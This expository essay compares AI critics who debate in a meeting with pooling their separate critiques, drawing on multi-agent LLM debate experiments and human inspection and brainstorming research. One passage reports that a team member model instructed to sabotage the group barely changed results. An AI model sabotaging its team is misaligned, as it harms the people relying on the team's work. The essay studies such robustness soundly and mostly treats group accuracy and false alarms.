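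Discussion is easier to separate from a second look with language models, because an experimenter can keep the instructions the same and change only what each model reads. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did this with up to 30 copies of a model. Each copy first answered a question alone and then revised its answer in two further rounds. The most common final answer counted as the team's.

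In the revision rounds, the prompt reminded each copy of its previous answer and asked it to consider what "other team members" had said. What it then read depended on the condition:

- In debate, it read the other copies' answers to the same question, with short explanations.
- In self-correction, it read its own previous answer, laid out as if a teammate had written it.
- In the irrelevant-text condition, it read other copies' answers to different questions, at about the same length as in debate.

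Debate corresponds to a meeting and self-correction to a second look. The irrelevant text is a placebo, included to check whether merely receiving extra text from supposed teammates changes the results.

Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. The table gives its accuracy on three sets of questions.

| Questions | One copy | 30 copies, self-correction | 30 copies, debate |
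| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Hard (724 multiple-choice questions) | 55.5% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM-Hard (1,017 arithmetic word problems) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) | 30.3% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

Accuracy on the arithmetic problems was 16 percentage points higher with debate than with a single copy, and 18 points higher with self-correction. Debate and self-correction were within two points of each other on all three sets, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For arithmetic, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 3.9-point advantage for self-correction to a 0.2-point advantage for debate. The interval is wider for the science questions, where debate could have been up to 4.5 points better than self-correction.

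The improvement on arithmetic came from revision, and the copies didn't need one another's answers to revise. When they voted on their first answers without revising them, accuracy stayed flat as the team grew from two copies to 30.

The arithmetic gain may be so large because of the answer format. The prompt required the model to answer before explaining its reasoning, so the first answer was close to a guess. In later rounds, the model could read an explanation before answering. A critic that reasons before reporting anything may gain much less from a second look. This is a reason not to expect an 18-point improvement elsewhere, though it would not make debate any better.

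Self-correction was also an imperfect second look, because the copy saw its own answer presented as a teammate's, which could make it more confident in a mistake. Self-correction still did about as well as debate. Based on the token counts that Bertalanič and Fortuna report, debate with 30 copies needed roughly ten times as much input as self-correction, because every copy had to read the answers of 29 others.

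### How debate reduces the variety of answers

Accuracy was similar, but the sets of final answers were very different. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the variety of answers as 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. This equals 1 if every copy gives the same answer, 2 if the copies split evenly between two answers, and 30 if all 30 answers differ.

| 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant text |
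| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic: variety of answers | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 |
| Arithmetic: all copies agree on a wrong answer | 26% | 3% | 2% |
| Multiple choice: variety of answers | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Multiple choice: all copies agree on a wrong answer | 30% | 24% | 14% |
| Science: variety of answers | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| Science: all copies agree on a wrong answer | 48% | 35% | 11% |

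Debate had its largest effect on arithmetic, where the copies initially disagreed a lot. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly agreed before any discussion, so there was little disagreement for debate to remove.

With irrelevant text, answers stayed about as varied as with self-correction on arithmetic, and more varied on the other two sets. So the convergence in debate came from reading relevant answers, not from the length of the prompt. Bertalanič and Fortuna also conclude from this placebo that the benefits usually credited to debate come from re-evaluation. For accuracy, that conclusion rests mainly on the comparison with self-correction, because they don't tabulate accuracy for the irrelevant-text condition.

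The copies learned from one another. In arithmetic debates among ten copies, 79 percent of copies with a wrong answer switched to the correct one when most of their peers had it. Only 24 percent of copies with the correct answer gave it up when most of their peers were wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, those figures were 89 and 60 percent.

This helps explain how individuals can improve without helping the team. A copy that switches to the majority answer may raise its own score, but the result of the vote stays the same. The team can also lose a correct minority answer when a copy abandons it, since that copy may have been the only one giving it.

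Bertalanič and Fortuna also modelled how quickly a debate converges. Suppose a copy that disagrees with the most common answer has a chance *a* of adopting it each time it sees a peer who gives it. If it sees *k* such peers in each of *t* rounds, the chance that it still disagrees at the end is

(1 − a)^(k × t)

Seeing four peers once should therefore have about the same effect as seeing one peer four times. The results roughly fit this, though less well with only one round of discussion. In arithmetic debates among ten copies, agreement between pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 to 0.54 when *k* times *t* was 2, and 0.66 to 0.69 when it was 12. Showing each model fewer peers will slow convergence, but extra rounds can cancel the effect.

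These experiments scored answers to questions, not lists of errors. A model has to give up its own answer to adopt another model's, but a critic can add another critic's finding to its list and keep everything it had already found. Discussion therefore doesn't have to shrink a list of errors the way it narrowed the range of answers. Much of the variety that debate removed from the arithmetic answers also consisted of wrong answers, since at most one of the different answers to a problem was correct. In a search for errors, those wrong answers would correspond to false alarms.

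When all the copies made the same mistake, a pool of their final answers could not contain the right one. At least one copy was therefore right on at most 74 percent of the arithmetic problems after debate and at most 97 percent after self-correction. The true figures could be much lower and closer together, because copies can also give different answers that are all wrong.

A small programming test comes closer to open-ended work. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B wrote solutions to 30 problems and then revised them after seeing either the other copies' code or only their own. Both groups solved 77 percent of the problems. The variety of the code, by the same measure as before, was about 1.9 when copies saw each other's work and 3.7 when they didn't. Here too, discussion made the work more alike without making it noticeably better, though with so few problems the equal success rates are only weak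 evidence that it doesn't help.

### Stronger models and mixed teams

Models that are better at answering questions showed even less variety after debating. With Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version of the main model, 30 copies had a variety of 1.24 on arithmetic after debate and 3.81 after self-correction. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, got 87 percent of the multiple-choice questions right on its own. After debate, five copies had a variety of 1.02, which is almost complete agreement. Copies of a better model agree more often because more of them are right, so the lower variety doesn't necessarily mean that they are easier to sway. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only answered questions alone, so the results don't show how the most capable models behave in a debate.

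Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that, of the approaches they tested, only using different models raises the limit on variety in debate. Their mixed teams had equal numbers of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, three small models from different developers. After debates among 30 models, variety rose from 1.79 to 2.25 on arithmetic, from 1.12 to 1.34 on the multiple-choice questions, and from 1.15 to 1.27 on the science questions. Even on arithmetic, a mixed team showed much less variety after debating than copies of a single model did after correcting themselves.

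More variety did not reliably mean more correct answers. Mixed teams got 32.0 percent of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 26.4 percent for Qwen alone. But they did worse than Qwen on the multiple-choice questions (44.5 percent against 57.9) and slightly worse on the science questions (30.3 percent against 31.8). These differences don't isolate the effect of mixing. The mixed teams answered only 200 questions from each of the two larger sets, and the three models differ in ability, so a weaker model can add variety just by making different mistakes.

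Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested the mixed teams only in debates, and did not have the same three models correct their own answers and then vote. Any advantage of a mixed team could therefore come from its members' different first answers, which a pool would also contain, rather than from their discussion.

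## Errors that meetings lose

Critics who meet may find new errors and still produce a worse report than their pooled critiques would, because they can also leave out errors they found alone. Psychologists have several explanations for why groups achieve less than their members could. Some, such as having to wait for a turn to speak, don't apply to language models. Others do, such as giving way to a majority.

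### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner described the problem with an equation in 1972. It appears in *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks*:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

A group's potential productivity is the most it could achieve, given what its members can do and what the task demands. Process loss is the part of this potential that the group fails to achieve because of how its members work together.

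In the earlier example with ten errors, three critics found six errors alone and a seventh when they met, but they reported only five. They could have reported all seven by writing down everything they knew, so their process loss was at least two errors, the same two that count as meeting losses. Process loss also includes errors that people never find because of the meeting, which can distract them, for example. Those errors aren't in anyone's notes, so the only way to estimate their number is to compare the meeting with critics who spend the same time working alone.

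### Why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas

Much of the evidence about causes comes from brainstorming, where people list as many ideas as they can and may not criticise one another's. Alex Osborn, who popularised the method, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block found that nominal groups, whose members worked alone, produced nearly twice as many different ideas as real groups of four.

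Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, reviewed 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18, and there was no difference in the other four, all of which used groups of only two people. They then ran four experiments with students in Germany to find out why nominal groups usually did better. They considered three explanations: people make less effort when others will contribute too, they fear what the others will think, or they lose ideas while they wait to speak.

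To test effort, they told some students that the experimenters would assess each person's ideas separately, and others that only the group's combined ideas would count. Nominal groups produced 84 ideas with individual assessment and 65 with collective assessment. Real groups produced 32 and 24. So people tried harder when they expected individual assessment, but the real groups remained far behind. The nominal groups also had more good ideas.

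Fear of judgement had a large effect on people working alone. They averaged 47 ideas per topic when nobody seemed to be watching, and 26 when they believed that judges were listening or that other students would later see a recording. But the experiment didn't show that this fear explains the poor results of real groups. If it does, adding observers should have harmed individuals more than groups, whose members already had an audience, and the difference between the two effects wasn't significant. With only 16 groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

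The last experiment tested the effect of waiting to speak. Some students sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their "group" was talking. Diehl and Stroebe varied whether these students had to wait until the lights were off to speak, and whether they could hear one another.

| Condition | Had to wait? | Heard the others? | Ideas per four people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
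| Real group in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, without earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, with no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half, even for students who heard nothing while they waited. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the difference was large enough to be clear. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992) reports similar results from an experiment with 171 psychology students. Groups produced significantly more ideas when they waited less, and evaluation by outsiders did no significant harm.

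The real groups talked for only 73 percent of the session, so they didn't simply run out of time. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so someone holding one while waiting to speak can't develop the next. They thought that writing ideas down might help.

These groups had no private phase before they met, so they resemble an inspection in which people read the document beforehand but search for errors only at the meeting. If critics write down their findings first, waiting can stop them from finding more errors, but it can't remove the ones they have written down. Waiting is therefore a better explanation of why meetings find so few new errors than of why they lose errors already recorded.

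### Which causes apply to AI critics

AI critics don't need to wait. They can all write at once, and each can finish its list before it reads anybody else's.

Some human teams have also worked this way. *Improving Software Inspections with Group Process Support* compared three sets of ten student groups. One set held ordinary inspection meetings, one recorded findings on large sheets of paper, and one typed messages that appeared on everyone's screen. The groups that typed found the most errors, and their members reported less domination by individuals and less time spent on side issues than members of the ordinary groups did.

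They also reported more information overload and felt that the group more often overlooked people's contributions. They submitted more duplicate findings and couldn't always see the whole list without scrolling. Sending messages in parallel lets everyone contribute but gives everyone more to read. AI critics read faster than students, but one of them still has to turn all those messages into a report and could accidentally omit something.

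Reduced effort is a problem for pools too. In Diehl and Stroebe's experiment, people who worked alone produced fewer ideas when they expected the experimenters to merge their lists. Diehl and Stroebe also cite an experiment by Harkins and Petty in which people produced fewer ideas if they thought everyone else had the same assignment. A language model has no obvious reason to save effort, but its prompt may still affect how thoroughly it searches. The simplest precaution is to leave any mention of the other critics out of the first-round prompts.

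A model also has no reputation to protect among its colleagues, but instructions can make it withhold findings. Diehl and Stroebe think their observers made people worry about quality and therefore produce fewer ideas. Prompting a model for only important findings may have a similar effect. In Yang and colleagues' code review experiments, one critic caught more bugs when prompted for a fuller list. This kind of withholding happens before any meeting, so it affects pooled critiques too.

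That leaves deference to the majority. It hardly matters in brainstorming, because nobody has to decide which ideas are right. But critics who write a joint report must decide which findings are true, and two who see nothing wrong with a line of code may persuade the third to withdraw a correct finding. Sending messages in parallel doesn't prevent this.

### How many errors inspection meetings lose

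In *A controlled experiment to assess the effectiveness of inspection meetings*, Bianchi, Lanubile and Visaggio (2001) had more than one hundred undergraduates inspect requirements documents. The students' pooled individual findings contained more true errors than their teams reported, because the meetings lost more errors that students had already found than they added new ones.

The same thing happened in the Vienna experiment with 31 teams, where the pools contained more errors of every severity class than the joint reports did. Grünbacher and colleagues report that meetings lost, on average, 32.2 percent of the errors in the pool and found new errors equal to 23.2 percent of it. New errors made up roughly a quarter of an average joint report, about the same as Humphrey's average gain rate, but the report was still about 9 percent shorter than the pool.

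The net effect varied widely between teams, averaging −8.9 percent with a standard deviation of 33.9. If the results roughly followed a normal distribution, about four teams in ten gained more errors than they lost. According to *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*, teams that put more effort into meeting also found more new errors. Discussion may be more useful when people have enough time for it, but the teams chose how long to continue, so some may have met longer because they kept finding errors.

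Results for every team and every error are available from an experiment at Osaka University. In *Investigating Defect Detection in Object-Oriented Design and Cost-Effectiveness of Software Inspection*, Sabaliauskaite (2004) had 54 third-year students each inspect one of two software designs, which contained 13 and 14 planted errors. Half of the students used a checklist, and the others each read from the perspective of a user, designer or implementer. All the students worked alone for up to an hour and then met in teams of three for up to half an hour.

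| | Nine checklist teams | Nine perspective teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True errors in the pools | 89 | 77 |
| Lost at the meetings | 21 (24%) | 12 (16%) |
| Gained at the meetings | 1 | 4 |
| True errors in the joint reports | 69 | 69 |

The 18 teams lost 33 (20 percent) of the 166 errors their members had found and gained only five. One team reported more errors than its pool contained, three reported the same number, and the other 14 reported fewer.

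Sabaliauskaite concluded that the perspective teams had similar gains and losses, because the differences weren't statistically significant. The data support that for only one of the designs, where five perspective teams had 45 errors in their pools and 44 in their reports, though one team made three of the four gains. On the other design, four perspective teams lost seven errors and gained none, and a test with four teams can easily miss a real difference. The journal article on the experiment, *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection* (2004), concludes that teams were less effective overall when they met.

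By contrast, McCarthy and colleagues reported that meetings in the Maryland experiment lost only about 5 percent of the pool. Those meetings could last up to two and a half hours, while Sabaliauskaite suspected that some of the Osaka teams had run out of time. In a later experiment, where teams met only to filter their findings, Grünbacher and colleagues saw losses of 2.7 percent. So losses of a fifth or a third aren't inevitable, but they can happen when people have to search, judge and write a report in a single session.

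### Findings that only one person made

In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, most of the errors that teams lost were ones that only one member had found. Such errors may also make up most of the pool, so this doesn't prove that they are more likely to be lost. For example, if three critics each had an independent 40 percent chance of catching any given error, only one critic would have found 55 percent of the errors in the pool.

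In the Vienna experiment with 31 teams, a meeting was less likely to lose an error if more people had found it beforehand, which confirmed earlier findings. Under this pattern, known as the plurality effect, an error that at least two people find independently will probably reach the joint report.

If only one person made a finding, only that person can explain and defend it, and they may be shy, tired or unsure. The finding is also less likely to be true than one that several people made independently. Lanubile and Mallardo (2003) studied nine remote inspections in which the discussion served only to remove false alarms, and concluded that teams might need to discuss only the findings that only one person had made. That would save time, but the true errors under discussion would be the ones that are easiest to lose.

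The Osaka data complicate this explanation. Members of a perspective team found far fewer of the same errors than members of a checklist team did, because each read for a different purpose. At least 42 of the 77 errors in the perspective teams' pools were found by only one member, compared with at most 37 of the 89 in the checklist teams' pools. If errors found by one member were always equally likely to be lost in a meeting, the perspective teams should have lost more errors, but they lost 12 and the checklist teams lost 21.

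With so few teams, this may be chance, but there is a plausible reason for it. If three people work through the same checklist and only one reports an error, the silence of the other two counts against it. But if only one of them is reading as a designer, the others have less reason to think they would have noticed a design error. Critics with different assignments might therefore be more willing to accept an error that only one of them found, provided they know what the others were looking for.

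### Teams of language models and their experts

Whether AI critics in a meeting would drop an error that only one of them found depends partly on what models do when one team member knows better than the rest. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Each model first gave its own answer. The models then discussed the question for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the team's answer.

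In one set of tests, the models had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The correct rankings came from NASA and the US Coast Guard. Only one model received the reasoning behind the experts' ranking. The researchers measured how far each item was from its correct position and added up the distances.

When nobody told the models who the expert was, the teams' total error was 79 percent larger than the expert's on the Moon task and 56 percent larger on the yacht task. When the prompt identified the expert and urged the others to defer to it, the figures were 82 and 59 percent, so identifying the expert evidently wasn't the main obstacle. Earlier experiments that Pappu and colleagues cite found that human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is.

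The transcripts suggest what went wrong. In one Moon discussion, some models wanted to rank a portable heater higher. The expert refused, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side and that spacesuits regulate temperature. Another model agreed that these points were valid, but still proposed a compromise that moved the heater up.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro classify such moves in 30 conversations per task. On the Moon task, teams did worse when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55 with the gap between team and expert) and when the expert conceded more (0.58). Teams in which non-experts deferred more did better. The tendencies were the same on the yacht task but weren't statistically significant. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the poor results, though averaging a correct ranking with a worse one can't improve it.

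Larger teams performed further below their expert. This makes sense if each member shifts the group's answer towards its own, because a lone expert has less influence among eight models than among two.

Giving little weight to any single member makes a group harder to mislead, though also harder to correct. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly got worse. For critics, the equivalent would be ignoring a colleague that raises false alarms.

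The ranking tests used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues tested teams drawn from a wider range of models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on 100 questions from each of five question-answering benchmarks. In these tests, the models differed in which questions they could answer correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

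| Benchmark | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Team | Team that knows its expert | At least one member right alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78 | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29 | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
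| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues compare the teams with the last column. Teams that didn't know who their expert was fell short of it by 6.3 percent (on MMLU-Pro) to 41.1 percent (on Humanity's Last Exam). The paper's abstract and conclusion give these figures for teams that did know, but the shortfall for those teams works out to between 4 and 24 percent.

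The last column resembles a pool, because it counts a question as solved if any member had the right answer before the discussion. That is a demanding standard for a team that has to settle on one answer. The teams did about as well as the best single model on four benchmarks and roughly ten points worse on mathematics. They beat the vote without discussion on all five, though by only two or three points on three of them, so some models with a right answer did persuade the others.

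Telling the teams in the prompt which member had the most expertise on each question helped on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. The researchers identified that member by checking who had answered the question correctly, which is impossible when the answer is unknown. Even with this help, the teams left some correct answers unused.

Proving that an error is real is often easier than proving where a heater belongs in a ranking. Research on human groups, which Pappu and colleagues also cite, suggests that a member who is right can prevail by demonstrating the solution. A critic can do this by supplying an input that crashes the program, since the other critics can run it themselves. If a critic instead claims that a requirement is ambiguous, it can only argue the point, so the meeting is probably more likely to drop that finding when no other critic made it.

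### Debate compared with solitary reflection

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models change one another's answers. They tested three small open models, each in teams of three identical copies. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer in three rounds. In debate, it received its own previous answer and those of the other two copies, while in reflection it received only its own.

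Reflection is a cleaner way to give a model a second look at its answer than the self-correction in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, where a copy saw its own answer labeled as a teammate's. The label matters, because when Batra and colleagues presented a teammate's text as the model's own, without changing a word, the odds that the model would prefer the answer in that text rose two- to fourfold.

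| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed answers already settled before any reasoning, debate | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| Changed answers already settled before any reasoning, reflection | 22% | 35% | 13% |
| Accuracy after debate, compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers in debate, compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

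For the first two rows, Batra and colleagues took cases where a copy had changed its answer, went back to the point where it had read the latest messages but written nothing, and forced it to answer immediately. In debate, about half or more of these immediate answers matched the one the copy would later give. Its written reasoning often justified a choice it had already made after reading the messages. If critics behave this way, a transcript in which a critic carefully explains why it is withdrawing a finding doesn't show that it checked the finding again.

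Qwen did more than blindly copy its colleagues' answers. Reading only a colleague's argument, without the final answer, multiplied the odds that Qwen would prefer the colleague's answer to its own by about 3.7. Reading only the answer multiplied them by about 1.8. A colleague's good track record also influenced the models more than the title of professor did, and a professor with a poor record influenced them less than a colleague about whom they knew nothing. Warning the models that a critic raises many false alarms might therefore lead them to dismiss its true findings too.

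Debate made the teams barely more accurate than their first vote, and the gain for Llama could be due to chance. But with all three models, teams agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. Accuracy can barely change while this happens because a team that is wrong by two votes to one gets the same score as a team that is wrong unanimously. When the dissenting member joins the majority, the team loses its one correct answer, which a pool would have kept.

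Among teams that split two to one at first and later agreed, 73 to 83 percent settled on the majority's original answer, so the lone copy prevailed in at most about a quarter of cases. Much of this deference is sensible because the majority is often right, but unanimous wrong answers also came most often from the original majority.

Batra and colleagues continued some debates for twelve rounds. By then, 94 to 99 percent of the teams that had disagreed at first were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent in reflection. By the formula for effective group size, three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The formula describes votes rather than pools, but a value so close to one means the copies are nearly always right or wrong together, so pooling their final answers would add almost nothing. Pooling their first answers would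 still work if those answers had been saved.

### What deference would do to a list of errors

If AI critics defer to a majority as these models do, a meeting is most likely to lose the errors that only one critic found. How much this matters depends on how many such errors there are. In each of the four groups in the earlier table, three critics each catch 40 percent of the errors. Suppose a meeting keeps every error that at least two critics found but drops half of those that only one found.

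| Critics | Pool's catch rate | Share of the pool with a single finder | Catch rate after the losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Similar, with easy and hard errors | 62% | 35% | 51% |
| Independent, with equally hard errors | 78% | 55% | 57% |
| Different strengths | 93% | 73% | 59% |

Critics with different strengths find the most errors when their critiques are pooled, so they have the most to lose by meeting. Meeting cuts their lead over the independent critics from 15 percentage points to two. They couldn't make up the loss by finding new errors, because the meeting drops 34 percent of all the errors in the work and the pool had missed only 7 percent. The critics with easy and hard errors could break even by finding a little over a quarter of the errors they had missed.

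The assumption that half of the lone findings disappear is only an illustration. Neither Pappu and colleagues nor Batra and colleagues gave their models lists of errors to discuss, and Batra and colleagues tested only small models. Deference may work differently with lists, since a critic can accept another critic's finding without giving up its own. Agreeable critics might even accept everything the others raise, and the meeting would then lose few errors but keep most of the false alarms.

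## False alarms and how they are removed

Pooling critiques keeps every true error that any critic found, but it also keeps every false alarm. Readers lose time on false alarms, and an author who changes something that was already correct may introduce a real error. Human meetings have a better record of removing false alarms than of finding errors, as in Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment. But false alarms can also be removed without a meeting if critics vote without talking or somebody tests whether a reported error is real.

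### Why false alarms build up in a pool

Suppose a text contains 20 errors, and each critic has an independent 40 percent chance of catching each one. Each critic also raises four false alarms that no other critic raises.

| Critics in the pool | True errors | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.0 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 15.7 | 12 | 57% |
| 10 | 19.9 | 40 | 33% |

On average, the tenth critic finds fewer than 0.1 new errors and raises four new false alarms. This happens because the text has only 20 errors, but a critic can misunderstand almost any correct passage.

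When critics make the same mistakes, their combined list is shorter, because merging turns ten copies of a false alarm into one. But these shared false alarms are harder to remove, because several critics will vote for or defend them.

How much a filter can achieve depends on how many false alarms there are. Sabaliauskaite cites two earlier studies, in which false alarms made up about 1 percent of the reported issues in one and about 50 percent in the other.

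### Experts search, groups judge

Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues (2000), in *The effectiveness of software development technical reviews*, used psychological research on groups to explain why some reviews find more errors than others. They concluded that the main factor is each member's skill at the task. According to Sabaliauskaite's summary of their theory, pooling is better for finding errors, but meetings are better for telling true errors from false alarms and so are more useful when members bring many false alarms.

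When too few members have made a finding for the plurality effect to get it accepted, the theory predicts that the verdict will depend on how well the group discusses it. Two experts should judge findings as well as any larger group, which suggests using many critics to search and only a couple of the best to filter. For AI critics, two strong models could judge the pooled findings of many cheap ones.

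Land, who worked with Sauer and Jeffery, ran two experiments on reviewing COBOL programs. According to Land's thesis, *Software group reviews and the impact of procedural roles on defect detection*, groups found more true errors than the average individual, but no more than their members' pooled individual reviews. Groups also filtered out some of their members' false alarms. But discussion can also create false alarms that nobody had raised beforehand, and groups whose members had roles such as moderator or reader reported more of these than groups without roles.

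The Osaka teams also reported fewer false alarms than their pools contained, according to *Assessing defect detection performance of interacting teams in object-oriented design inspection*, but they lost a fifth of their true errors. A team that forgot a fifth of its findings at random would report fewer false alarms too, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the teams were good at telling false alarms from true errors. To show that, a team would have to drop a larger share of its false alarms than of its true errors.

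### A meeting used only to filter

Grünbacher and colleagues measured both shares in Vienna in 2002. They had 37 computer science students use a checklist to inspect a 47-page requirements document with more than 90 planted errors. The students first worked alone and entered their findings into a computer system. They then met in seven teams, each supervised by a manager who had merged its members' findings into one list. The teams were not supposed to look for new errors.

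Each student rated every finding on the list from 1 (not an error) to 5 (a major error). The system showed the manager where the ratings differed, and the team discussed only those findings until it agreed on a rating.

| Team | False alarms removed | True errors lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30.1% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 16.2% | 0% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0% |
| 6 | 4.3% | 0% |
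| 7 | 19.6% | 0% |
| Average | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Every team removed a larger share of its false alarms than of its true errors, so the students could tell the two apart to some extent. But the average team kept about 85 percent of its false alarms. Grünbacher and colleagues suspect this is because errors in a requirements document are hard to define. For example, teams had more trouble judging findings about the introductory chapter than those about the diagrams and data models.

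To see what would have happened without discussion, the researchers then averaged each team's ratings and removed every finding whose average fell below a threshold. A higher threshold removed more false alarms but also more true errors. They tried thresholds from 1.34 to 3 and concluded that this method told true errors from false alarms about as well as the meetings did. In practice, a team would have to choose its threshold without knowing which findings were true.

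The meetings took 100 minutes on average, and Grünbacher and colleagues put the time without discussion at 80 minutes. So most of the time went on reading and rating the findings, which a vote requires too. In the earlier Vienna experiment, where teams also looked for new errors, meetings took 293 minutes. The two experiments differed in their goals as well as their tools, so comparing them doesn't show how much time the computer system saved.

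### When a finding is worth keeping

Whether removing 15.5 percent of the false alarms justifies losing 2.7 percent of the true errors depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed error.

Let c be the cost of reporting a false alarm, such as the time a programmer spends looking into it, and let m be the cost of leaving out a true error. If a finding has probability p of being true, reporting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and dropping it has an expected cost of p × m. Reporting is cheaper when p × m is larger than (1 − p) × c, which is the same as

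p > c / (c + m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a finding belongs in the report only if it is more likely true than false. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even a finding with a 2 percent chance of being true belongs in the report.

The same reasoning applies to a meeting used as a filter. Suppose a pool holds 100 false alarms and 40 true errors. At the average rates from Vienna, a meeting would remove 15.5 false alarms and lose 1.08 true errors, or about 14 false alarms removed for each true error lost. The filter is therefore worthwhile only if missing a true error is less than about 14 times as bad as reporting a false alarm, even before counting the effort of the meeting. The report's precision would rise from 29 percent to 32 percent.

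Teams varied widely around these averages. With the same pool, a team that filtered like Team 1 would lose more than six true errors, and filtering would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than about five times as bad as a false alarm. The other six teams removed 13.1 percent of their false alarms on average and lost 0.6 percent of their true errors, so their filtering would be worthwhile as long as a miss were less than about 56 times as bad.

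The break-even point also depends on the share of findings that are false alarms. That share was roughly 60 percent in Vienna, judging by how much each team's whole list shrank, compared with 71 percent in this example. With the Vienna share, the break-even point falls from 14 to about nine. Filtering is more attractive when a larger share of findings is false, because there are more false alarms to remove and fewer real errors to lose.

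The rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but a reader who sees too many may stop reading. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, but it closed the scheme permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed flaws below 5 percent. Each false report may have taken only a little time, but together they ended a scheme that had also brought in true reports.

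### Dividing the work among AI critics

To count false alarms properly, an experimenter needs work that is known to be correct. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, used a program to write 300 short credit memos, the documents in which a bank assesses a loan applicant. Language models checked each memo against six requirements, one of which was that the applicant's monthly income be the same wherever it appeared. Of these 1,800 checks, 664 had a planted error and 1,136 did not. After Liu clarified the wording of two requirements, a second program and Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed all the labels recording whether each check had an error.

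In one setup, a single agent checked all six requirements. In the second, three agents using the same model checked two requirements each and never communicated. The second setup is neither a meeting nor a pool, because only one agent judges each requirement. But Liu also had the single agent repeat the whole review three times, which produces a pool. Each cell in the table gives the share of errors caught, then the share of correct items wrongly flagged.

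| Model | One agent | Three agents, divided work | Flagged in at least two of three reviews | Flagged in any of three reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 58.9% / 14.0% | 85.4% / 35.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 84.0% / 4.8% | 95.6% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 84.3% / 0.3% | 92.9% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 99.7% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.1% |

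Dividing the work helped the three weaker models catch more errors, but all four models raised more false alarms. For Haiku, the increase in false alarms could be due to chance. Liu also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct items passed, which changed by two percentage points or less. So the agents may have become more likely to flag items without getting better at telling errors from correct items. The divided setup also used more than twice as much text as the single agent.

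Many of the new false alarms arose because agents didn't know what the others were checking. With Sonnet, the agent checking that income figures were consistent often flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance to the monthly income. Another agent was responsible for checking sums like that one. The single agent was given both requirements and didn't make this mistake.

Liu then added a short note showing each agent the requirements that the others were judging. Sonnet's false alarms fell from 15 to 3, and Haiku's from 28 to 15, which would leave fewer to remove in a meeting. The note didn't clearly help either Qwen model. Haiku and the larger Qwen model also caught about two percentage points fewer errors with the note, though that drop could be due to chance.

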